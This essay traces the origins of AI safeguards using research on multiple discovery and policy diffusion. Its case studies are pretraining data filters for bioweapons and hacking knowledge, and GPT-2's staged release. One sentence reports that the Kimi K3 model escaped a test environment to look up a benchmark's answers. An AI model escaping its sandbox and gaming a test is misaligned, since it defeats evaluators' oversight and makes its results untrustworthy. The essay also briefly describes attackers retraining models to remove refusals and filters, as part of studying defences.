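# Who invented AI safeguards? Independent parallel origins and the limits of single-origin stories

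## Single-origin stories and what research on multiple discovery shows

An AI safeguard is a practice, rule or technique meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Staged release, for example, means releasing a model in steps, with time between them to study the risks. Capability evaluation means testing before release whether the model can do something dangerous. Incident reporting means recording a harm or near miss and passing it to a database, a regulator or the public. Between 2019 and 2026, laboratories, universities and governments adopted many such measures, and often several adopted much the same one within months or a few years of each other.

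People telling the history of a safeguard tend to credit it to one person or company. According to one common account, the AI company Anthropic began the practice of publishing frontier safety frameworks with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and its rivals followed. These frameworks tie levels of model capability to required protections.

A story like this usually contains three claims: that Anthropic was first (priority), that the others adopted frameworks because Anthropic had (influence), and that without Anthropic there would have been no such frameworks, or none for a long time (necessity). The three are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Dates settle priority. Influence depends on what the later adopters knew and why they acted. Necessity can't be checked directly, because it depends on what would have happened without Anthropic.

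The telephone shows that an inventor can have priority without having influenced a rival or been necessary to the invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions with the US patent office within hours of each other in 1876. If Bell's came first and Gray had worked alone, Bell has priority but did not influence Gray, though he may well have influenced people who built telephones afterwards. The claim that Bell was necessary fails almost completely, because without him the world would still have got a telephone from Gray. Sociologists call a discovery or invention that two or more parties make independently a multiple. A multiple can remove most of the reasons for caring who was first, even if it doesn't change the answer.

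### The theory of multiples

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of multiples in 1922. Its 148 entries, taken from histories of science and technology, include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the centrifugal pump. Ogburn and Thomas used the list as evidence that some inventions are probably inevitable. An inventor mostly combines things that a culture already has. Once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will put an engine in a boat. Need alone contributes much less, since parents in earlier centuries wanted to keep their babies alive as much as later parents did, but medicine could not help them.

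Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, stated the hypothesis more carefully, suggesting that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the required knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem, whether because of a social need or developments within the science itself. He also pointed out that the hypothesis was its own best example, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels, Einstein and many others had all come upon it.

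Two years earlier Merton had gone further. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes his proposal that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including apparent singletons, the discoveries that only one person seems to have made. He thought many of these would have been multiples if other people working toward the same result had not read about it and turned to something else. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton supported this idea by arguing that scientists would hardly worry so much about priority if they did not expect rivals. Henry Cavendish's work provides better evidence. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made the same discoveries again because no announcement had stopped them.

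Merton still thought that individuals matter. In his view, a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would together have made the same discoveries, but later. He also limited his claim of inevitability to conditions that were "still poorly identified", because historians know about the two people who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it and failed.

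### How much could be luck?

A statistical model can partly fill that gap. The blog post *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) describes one for mathematical proofs. Once researchers first conceive of a theorem as a conjecture, any of them might prove it at any time, and each proof counts as an arrival, like a bus at a stop. If the researchers work in isolation, so that one proof neither hastens nor prevents the next, the number of proofs by a given date follows a Poisson distribution.

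That distribution has one parameter, μ, the mean number of discoverers per idea. The probability that an idea has exactly k discoverers is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!. If μ is 1, about 37% of ideas have no discoverer, another 37% have one, and the remaining 26% have two or more (18% have two, 6% have three and 2% have more). Anyone who looked only at the discovered ideas would see that about four in ten were multiples, and might conclude that discovery is close to inevitable, even though more than a third of the ideas within reach were never found.

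A list of multiples leaves out ideas that nobody had, but the model lets us estimate their share. Under a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3. In the 1922 list, about 90 entries name two claimants and about 35 name three, which gives estimates of roughly 1.2 for μ and a little under a third for the share of missed ideas. The fit is imperfect, since with that mean we would expect about 13 entries with four or more claimants, and the list has about 23.

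Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of his publications, reports a 1978 statistical test that followed a suggestion by Price. The Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in the lists of multiple discoveries collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. Simonton concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail to happen, and that luck plays too great a part for either the "great genius" theory or social determinism to be right. A year later he compared chance, genius and the spirit of the times as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by the spirit of the times.

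The good fit may not prove much, since many processes would produce plenty of double discoveries, fewer triples and even fewer larger multiples. Even so, the model shows that we can't infer from some ideas having several discoverers that every idea would have had one, though Merton's readers found that inference natural.

### How often it happens

Lists of famous cases show that multiple discoveries occur, but measuring how common they are also requires counting the discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, an article in a newsletter on innovation research, brings together several attempts to do this.

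The simplest way to measure multiple discovery is to ask scientists whether they have been scooped, as Hagstrom did in the spring of 1966 with 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. His paper, *Competition in Science* (1974), reports that more than 60% had been scooped at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk per project is about 2.5%, assuming respondents were on average halfway through their projects.

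In structural biology, researchers can count nearly all multiple discoveries. Those who work out a protein's shape normally deposit their model in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished closely related work without relying on anybody's memory. They found multiple discovery in 2.9% of proteins from 1999 to 2017, which is strikingly close to the result of a survey from the 1960s.

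Painter and colleagues studied technical words that first appeared in articles on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011, keeping the 3,488 that appeared again in a later year. In 197 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the same word in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so the rate of independent introduction is lower. Clancy guesses it is 2 to 3%.

Bikard searched for pairs of papers that other authors habitually cite together inside one set of brackets, on the theory that such pairs report the same finding. He found 10,927 in PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. Many had appeared back to back in the same journal issue, one way editors acknowledge simultaneous discoveries. The number of pairs is under 0.04% of PubMed's 29.3 million papers, but most of those papers could not have qualified, because the method requires papers with several citations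 and citing articles with accessible full text. If one paper in ten qualified, the figure would be about 0.4%; if one in a hundred, nearer 4%. The pairs therefore do not establish how common simultaneous discovery is, though they are useful for other purposes.

Patents give the lowest rate of multiple discovery. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent, so when two parties filed for substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to determine who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Applicants filed about 6.3 million successful applications over the corresponding years, so the rate is about 0.02%, even if every decision involved true independent invention. However, the count omits inventors who gave up after finding a rival's patent.

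These rates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because each researcher had a different test for "the same idea". All of them are far below the rates implied by the famous lists. In the Poisson model, a rate of 2.9% among discovered proteins corresponds to a mean of about 0.06 discoverers, whereas the 1922 list gives a mean of about 1.2. The gap is most likely because Ogburn and Thomas worked from histories of science, which cover important discoveries.

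Important discoveries attract more discoverers because many people work on a problem when everyone can see that it matters. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what a scientist could have known before starting work, and compared that with the number of groups that pursued it. The promising proteins drew far more groups, and the busiest cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved collected 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In Hagstrom's study, much-cited scientists were also more likely to report that somebody had beaten them to a result.

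The chance of rediscovery makes a large difference to how necessary an idea's original discoverer was. Let p be the chance in any one year that somebody else comes up with an idea after its discoverer drops it. The chance that nobody does so in 20 years is (1 − p)²⁰. For an ordinary idea, with p at 2 to 3%, that is between 54 and 67%, so the idea is more likely than not to stay lost for two decades. With p at 10%, which Clancy thinks plausible for important work, it is 12%. These figures assume that p stays constant, but it may not, because a field can move towards a missed idea or away from it. If the 2 to 3% risk covers a two-year project rather than a single year, the chance that an ordinary idea stays lost rises to between 74 and 82%. Clancy concludes that central ideas are likely to be found even if their first discoverers drop them, but that peripheral ones may not be. He worries most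 about ideas that turn out to be important but did not look it beforehand, since few people were looking for them.

By the same calculation, independent reinvention is unlikely over short periods. Even at 10% a year, the chance that an independent second version appears within three years is 27%. When several laboratories produce matching AI safeguard policies within months, either something has made the idea far more conspicuous than an important scientific problem usually is, or the laboratories did not arrive at it independently.

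Periods when scientists were cut off from each other also provide a rough test of necessity claims. During the First World War, the share of citations going to work from the enemy side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that their subjects drifted further apart each year until the war ended. If discoveries did not depend on contact between scientists, one would expect the two sides to have kept making the same ones. The Cold War produced similar cases. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He finally got help from a Soviet mathematician whose colleagues had done a lot of work on such questions. So a necessity claim can be true, at least for a community and for a few decades, but being first does not help establish it.

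### Two objections to the theory

*Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) summarises the views of critics who complain that some cases fit the label "multiple" much better than others. The critics are right, and Ogburn and Thomas knew about the problem. They said their most serious difficulty was that one person's contribution was often more complete than another's. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different things, yet they kept the nebular hypothesis, which Laplace had worked out in more scientific detail than Kant. The telescope has nine claimants, and the dispute over it is unresolved. One entry in geometry pairs Saccheri in 1733 with Lobachevsky in 1840, which is hardly evidence that the discovery was ready to be made in 1733.

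Whether an invention has one origin or several depends on how specifically it is described, and the facts alone do not determine which description to use. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all invented the light bulb if "light bulb" means an electric lamp that glows inside glass. If it means a lamp with a particular filament, vacuum and supply of current, each of them invented something different. Similarly, "testing a model before release" will have many origins, while a policy with one specific set of thresholds may have a single author. Someone who credits a safeguard to one laboratory and someone who denies it can both be right, if the first is talking about the document and the second about the idea.

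The other objection is that Merton's thesis is hard to refute. A discovery made independently by two people confirms it, but Merton also treats a discovery made by only one person as a multiple that somebody forestalled, so it is unclear what would count against the thesis. Scientists' anxiety about priority doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only that they believe they have rivals, and those rivals may never complete the discovery.

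A study by Lück and colleagues, which Clancy describes, bears directly on forestalling. It found that when the US patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15%. This suggests that news of an invention prevents some repeats, but not very many. The wartime divergence counts against the strong form of the thesis, but a more modest version survives and is still useful. Many important singletons had a second discoverer somewhere behind the first, and the fact that only one name is attached to an idea is poor evidence that only one person could have had it.

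A multiple discovery also doesn't show what caused it. Brooke points out that philosophers have used simultaneous discovery to argue that the data compelled the conclusion, while others have used it to argue that the economy did. Even Darwin and Wallace, the usual example, were independent only of each other. Both came from industrial, competitive Britain, and both were influenced by Malthus, whom each remembered at the critical moment.

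### Why safeguards are different

All of this research concerns findings and inventions, where the rules of credit discourage repetition. A scientist who repeats a known result gets little reward, and the patent office turns the second inventor away. People therefore check what others have done and avoid repeating it. They also care intensely about being first, even if they say otherwise. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography says its subject was indifferent to priority, a priority fight will follow a few pages later. One of his examples is a biography of the surgeon William Halsted, which cites Harvey Cushing's description of him as indifferent to such matters. Some twenty pages later, it includes a letter in which Halsted says that he anticipated all of a rival's work by five or six years.

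Most of this is reversed for safeguards. Copying one generally infringes no one's rights and is often welcome, because regulators and the public would like every developer to test its models, whoever thought of testing first. Merton defended multiples in science as "redundant, but not necessarily superfluous", because a second announcement gives a neglected discovery another chance to be noticed. The case for repeating a safeguard is much simpler, since one laboratory's tests do nothing about the dangers of another's model.

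Five similar safeguards are much weaker evidence of independent invention than five similar theorems would be. Scientists who know that someone else has already made a discovery have a reason not to pursue it, while a laboratory that knows about a rival's safeguard has a reason to adopt it.

Calling a safeguard inevitable also means something different from calling a discovery inevitable, because a safeguard costs money or delays a product, and a company may understand one for years without using it. It is therefore harder to establish that someone else would have adopted the measure than that someone else would have thought of it, and a laboratory with no claim to the idea might still deserve credit for using it first. Agreement between companies is also weaker evidence than agreement between scientists. Two scientists reaching the same result gives some reason to believe it, though Merton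 noted that people have independently arrived at the same errors. Two companies that adopt the same safeguard may only have found the same cheap way to satisfy a critic.

Long before AI laboratories existed, anthropologists had a similar argument about how much of its culture a people had invented and how much it had borrowed. They found cases of independent invention, but borrowing was far more common, even between peoples who lived far apart and seldom met. AI developers are in much closer contact, since they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

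## How to tell independent invention from copying, a shared source or a common pressure

Close contact between AI developers makes copying easy, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard spread that way. When two organisations adopt similar safeguards within a short time, there are four possible explanations. Copying means that one adopts the measure because it knows of the other's version. A shared source means that both draw on the same earlier paper, adviser or practice in another industry. A common pressure is an outside event or demand, such as a scandal or a new law, that pushes both towards a similar response. Independent invention means that each works the measure out without help from the other.

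A common pressure explains why two organisations acted when they did, but not where they got the idea, so it can occur alongside independent invention, copying or a shared source. Suppose a newspaper reports that chatbots will explain how to make a poison, and two companies that never speak to each other both add a filter that week. They have invented the filter independently in response to the same pressure. If one had phoned the other to ask what it was doing, the pressure would be the same, but the second filter would be a copy. The parts of a single safeguard can also have different origins. For example, a company might take the idea of a danger threshold from a rival but work out the number itself.

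Each explanation leads us to expect different evidence:

| | Dated private work | Contact between the parties | Shared arbitrary details | Problem each party said it was solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent invention | Each has drafts or code from before it could have seen the other's version | None needed | No more than chance would produce | May differ |
| Copying | The later party has nothing from before the earlier version reached it | Some route from one to the other, such as a publication or a new employee | Several, perhaps including mistakes | The later party often repeats the earlier party's account |
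| Shared source | Both start after the source appeared | Each has a link to the source, but they need none to each other | Several, all of them present in the source | Both use the source's terms |
| Common pressure | Both start, or suddenly speed up, after the same event | Both deal with the same regulator, court or critic | Only those that the law or the critic specified | Both name the same event or demand |

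Dated private work is the best of this evidence, but outsiders seldom see it. A draft from before a rival's announcement shows that its author didn't copy the announcement, although the author may still have heard about the rival's plans privately. Evidence of contact is much easier to find but proves little, because so many senior people in the field know each other that a historian could link almost any two laboratories. Statements about motive are most believable when they are inconvenient for whoever makes them, for example when a company admits that it acted because of a lawsuit.

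### What a shared detail is worth

Editors of ancient texts work out which manuscripts descend from which by looking for shared mistakes. Two scribes can both have a correct reading for many reasons, but they are unlikely to drop the same line independently. Likewise, a flaw shared by two safeguards is stronger evidence of copying or a common source than a shared sound feature is, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much stronger.

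Suppose two laboratories publish testing policies, and before comparing them we think there is a one in four chance that the later laboratory copied the earlier one, or odds of 1 to 3. Both policies require testing before release. Almost any sensible policy would, so assume the probability that the later policy has this feature is 0.99 if the laboratory copied and 0.9 if it worked alone. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the ratio of those probabilities, which is 1.1. The chance of copying rises from 25% to about 27%.

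Suppose that both policies also require a gap of exactly 45 days between the last test and the release. Nothing about the risk favours 45 days over 40 or 50. Let the probability of a match be 0.4 if the laboratory copied, since a copyist may well change the number, and 0.02 if it worked alone. The ratio is now 20, and the chance of copying rises to 87%. If the two gaps had differed, the ratio would have been 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61, and the chance would have fallen only to 17%. A match on an arbitrary detail is therefore much stronger evidence against independent invention than a mismatch is for it.

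These probabilities are invented, and in real cases people will disagree about them and about which details are arbitrary. A 90-day gap would be weaker evidence of a connection than a 45-day one, because 90 days is a familiar deadline in software security and two laboratories might have chosen it independently. A match of 45 days would be just as likely if the same consultant had advised both laboratories as if one had copied the other. A shared detail can show that two policies are related, but we need dates and evidence of contact to find out whether one copied the other or both drew on a third source.

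### Galton's problem

Related cases also distort counts of how many organisations reached the same conclusion. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper that used information on some 350 peoples to argue that certain marriage customs tend to go together. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of these peoples were independent of each other, a question anthropologists still call Galton's problem. If several had taken their customs from one ancestor or neighbour, Tylor had counted one observation several times.

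Statisticians have a simple formula for its size. If n observations each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of independent observations would be equally precise if there were

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of them, so this is the effective number of independent cases. With r at 0 it equals n, and with r at 1 it equals one, however many cases there are.

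Twelve companies have adopted frontier safety frameworks. If the correlation between them, r, is 0.5, they count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent cases. Adding more companies would barely raise that number, because it can never exceed 1/r, which here is two. Even if r were only 0.1, the twelve would count as fewer than six. Nobody has measured r for AI companies, and the formula assumes that every pair is equally close, although a company is surely closer to one founded by its former staff than to one on another continent. Still, people who cite the number of adopters as proof that a safeguard is an obvious idea implicitly assume that r is near zero, which is hard to believe of companies that hire from each other.

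Anthropologists partly solved the problem by choosing better samples. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into some 200 groups of closely related cultures, and he and Douglas White then built a standard sample of 186 cultures with relatively weak links between them. This remedy isn't available for frontier AI because there are only a few dozen serious developers. A sample of unrelated ones might have two or three members.

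### Theories of pressure and spread

Sociologists have studied the same question in companies and governments. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike, and described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from the state or from others that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, since managers who don't know what works tend to imitate organisations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in the same places, read the same things and carry the same habits from job to job.

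Only coercive pressure is a common pressure in the sense used here. Mimetic pressure leads to copying, and normative pressure mostly works through shared sources. All three probably act on AI companies, which face the same regulators, are very unsure what makes a model safe, and recruit from a small pool of researchers. So when someone attributes a wave of similar safeguards to "institutional pressure", we still need to ask which pressure they mean.

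Political scientists and sociologists who study how policies spread between countries make finer distinctions. Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett (2006), introducing a set of studies on the spread of economic and political liberalism, distinguished coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Under coercion, a powerful state or lender requires a policy in exchange for something a government needs. Under competition, a government adopts a policy because its rivals for trade or investment have done so. Governments that learn adopt a policy because it has worked elsewhere, and governments that emulate adopt it because respectable countries have it, whether or not it works.

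Learning and emulation are both forms of copying, but they produce different patterns of adoption. Laboratories that learn from each other should adopt a safeguard after evidence that it reduces harm, and drop it after evidence that it doesn't. Laboratories that emulate will adopt it once prestigious laboratories have, largely regardless of the evidence. For most AI safeguards, there was hardly any evidence of effectiveness when the second and third laboratories adopted them. Much of the copying must therefore have been closer to emulation, or to competition for the trust of customers and regulators.

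A sequence of adoptions that looks like copying may have another cause. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) models governments that choose between policies without knowing at first how well they work. It compares a version in which each government learns only from its own experiments with one in which governments also learn from each other's. The two versions produce many of the same patterns, including several that scholars had taken as evidence of diffusion. Even when they don't learn from each other, similar governments with similar problems adopt similar policies, some earlier than others, so the later ones seem to follow the earlier ones.

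The two versions lead to different behaviour in some cases. A government that can watch its neighbours has a reason to wait and let them take the risks of experimenting, and it can avoid a policy that has already failed next door, whereas one that learns only from its own experience will repeat the failure. For safeguards, then, a laboratory's response to the failure of a rival's measure is more informative than the order in which laboratories adopted that measure.

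John Kingdon doubted that searching for an idea's originator was worth much. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on US health and transport policy, and found that tracing an idea to its origin led to an endless regress, because each source had got it from an earlier one. He thought it more useful to ask why an idea, often one that had been around for years, caught on when it did.

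Kingdon's argument is strong against claims about who first had a general idea, but weaker against claims about who first made a specific filter or dataset, because somebody must have made it first. Despite the regress, we can also still ask whether one laboratory knew what another was doing. Removing dangerous biological material from training data is a good case for these tests, because three organisations described it within about two weeks.

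### Three filters in August 2025

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous collection of text. Developers usually try to make the model safe afterwards by training it to refuse dangerous requests. But users find ways around refusals, and if a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, they can train the refusals away. Removing dangerous text before pretraining is meant to keep the model from learning the dangerous information at all.

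OpenAI mentioned the practice on 5 August, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", but not how much it removed. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, add that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether this had helped, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut. Once both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". However, the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving ordinary biology data, and gives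 little evidence about the filter for hazardous material.

The most detailed study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), came out a few days later from a team at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, identical except for how their data was filtered. They first searched every document automatically for terms typical of papers on dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every document with two or more such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter sent those documents to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. It used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

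The team tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder form of the biology questions, with no clear loss on unrelated subjects, although EleutherAI's blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, mentions slight losses on a general-knowledge test under the strictest filter. To simulate an attack, the team then retrained the models on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the material that the filter was meant to exclude. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one had at the start, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

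When given a passage containing the dangerous fact, the filtered models could use it nearly as well as unfiltered ones, so a filtered model with a search engine might find much of what had been removed from its training data. A second safeguard, applied after training, reduced this problem, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), on 19 August. The team tested six ways of recognising text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small language model trained to label documents as harmful or harmless, and used it to filter the training data for new models. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third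 of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. A much larger model had been the best of the six at sorting made-up examples, but surprisingly it didn't help with real data. When the team added it as a second check, WMDP accuracy rose slightly.

### Applying the tests

The publication dates are a misleading guide to whether the teams copied one another or reacted to the same event that summer. OpenAI published first by a few days, followed by the *Deep Ignorance* team and then Anthropic, but OpenAI reused its gpt-oss filters from GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, dated 8 August 2024, mentions removing such material from the training data, and outside testers were already working with early versions of GPT-4o in March 2024. A pretraining filter has to exist before pretraining, so OpenAI probably had it at least 17 months before the gpt-oss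 card appeared.

Hardly anyone treated the 2024 line as the start of anything. OpenAI itself played down filtering, writing that most of the effective safety work happened after pretraining. We know about the earlier filter only because the company chose to mention it in a list of measures. Other developers may have had one even earlier without disclosing it. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, as saying that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could easily do such filtering, "and who knows if they do it". EleutherAI attributes the secrecy to competition and the fear of copyright suits.

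O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, and Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, almost certainly did not copy each other's experiments. Pretraining and comparing several models takes far longer than the days between the two publications, and Chen and colleagues describe the other work as concurrent. The large model they tested as a classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also suggests an early start, since Anthropic had released it in 2024 and had since replaced it. O'Brien and colleagues credit Biderman with the original idea for their project, and they list several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that had mentioned filtering while the project was under way.

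The two teams were connected, however. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, and Ethan Perez, who co-wrote Anthropic's post, had written a paper together in 2023 that compared ways of keeping unwanted text from shaping a model, including filtering. Both of the 2025 publications cite it. The experiments were separate, but both teams had learned about the subject partly from the same work, and Korbak and Perez had learned from each other.

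The details of the three filters also suggest that they were not copied, because they differ in almost everything a copyist could have taken. EleutherAI and its partners used a word list followed by a small classifier, Anthropic used a trained language model alone, and OpenAI used its moderation tools and safety classifiers. All three organisations did use the WMDP benchmark. Two of them used it to measure their filters, while at OpenAI, Wallace and colleagues used its questions to train a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, which they built to estimate the worst an attacker could do. They did not have to choose WMDP, so its use by all three is good evidence of a shared source for the testing, but it would be a mistake to infer that the filters also had a common origin.

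The three organisations also described different problems. EleutherAI wanted protections suited to open-weight models, since the usual ones depend on the developer controlling access. Biderman had another motive. She told Goldman that she was tired of hearing companies claim their datasets were too large for anyone to know what was in them. Anthropic's team cited the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and the difficulty of removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it. In 2024 OpenAI presented its filter as an extra layer of defence for a model whose weights it kept private, and a year later it reused the filter for models whose weights it was about to release openly.

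The general idea of keeping dangerous research out of training data was public well before any of this. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at MIT in which three small groups of students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how one might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and offered advice on obtaining them. Since a model can't disclose information that wasn't in its training data, the paper proposed that experts identify the most dangerous publications and developers leave them out of training. It estimated that removing under 1% of the papers in the PubMed index would eliminate nearly all of the risk. Anyone working on the problem in 2025 could have read the paper, but they may not have.

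Tracing the idea further back soon leads to the regress that Kingdon described. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a later study of the technique, and *Deep Ignorance* both cite a 2021 paper by Ngo and colleagues on filtering training data to reduce harm from language models. A decade before that paper, a US government advisory board applied the same idea to human readers when it asked two scientific journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu. The board should not be credited with inventing data filtering, but it is hard to say at which step the credit should begin.

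A common pressure may help explain why so much appeared in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that their newest models were nearing the point where they might help novices make biological weapons, or could already have reached it. Such warnings were a reason to revisit an old proposal, but they can't explain OpenAI's first filter, which came earlier.

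Most likely, the idea had been circulating since 2023 at the latest, several groups separately turned it into working filters, and growing alarm about biological weapons encouraged them to publish. If so, the invention did not depend on any one organisation. *Deep Ignorance* still deserves a good deal of credit because it showed publicly how to build such a filter and how much it achieves, which OpenAI had not done despite having one for more than a year.

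### Moonshot's filter for hacking, October 2026

Fourteen months later a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, applied the same idea to hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced an improved version of the open-weight model Kimi K3, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both from the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

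Moonshot tested the result internally by having the model write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. *Deep Ignorance* had reported a much larger effect for biology. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the gap makes sense if hacking depends mostly on general programming ability, which no filter can remove without ruining the model for programmers. Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, which appear in a limited number of documents.

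By October 2026 anyone at Moonshot could have read about the earlier filters, so independent invention is less plausible here than it was in 2025, but there is no direct evidence of copying. Outside pressure is much easier to document. NIST, the US standards agency, had reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks when American and British government testers asked it to. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips, and Kimi K3 had drawn further scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) also connects the announcement to wider fears that more autonomous AI will make hacking worse.

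Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability. OpenAI had made a similar argument for gpt-oss, saying that it would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. This resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because any company releasing a powerful open model will want to say that it adds little to the existing danger. Moonshot was more specific, saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If another developer starts using a three-month margin, that will be much better evidence of copying.

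## Staged release of text generators in 2019

The usual history of staged release begins with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. It could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on most popular subjects. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI released only a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. (OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and both figures appear in accounts from that year.) A retrospective from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits OpenAI in its title, *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About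 Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*.

OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), did not mention stages. OpenAI described its decision to withhold the model as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" came in a May update, when, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance. Someone might therefore call either the February decision or the May plan to release the model in steps the invention.

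### What happened between the stages

A small model is less useful to a propagandist than a larger one of the same family, but it behaves similarly enough that people can learn from it before deciding whether to release the next size. In May, OpenAI considered how easily users could generate coherent text with each version, how much human work this took, how soon other groups might publish something similar, and what misuse it could observe or infer. It judged that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the first, but that many others could already train a model as good. It also published many sample texts from all four sizes, including the two it was still withholding, to help researchers learn to detect such text.

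OpenAI gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger models, and by August it had four such partners. Cornell University was studying whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute was studying how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was testing it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether its output could still be detected after the model was trained further on specialised text. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models with each other.

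OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported an early finding that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected passages as the model generated text, so the 72% figure is for GPT-2 working with a human editor.

Detectors were right a little over 90% of the time, but at that accuracy most of the articles they flagged would be false alarms if machine-written articles were rare. Suppose that one article in 1,000 is machine-written and that a detector is 95% accurate on both machine-written and human-written articles. Out of 100,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 4,995 human-written ones, more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection. OpenAI thought that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99%.

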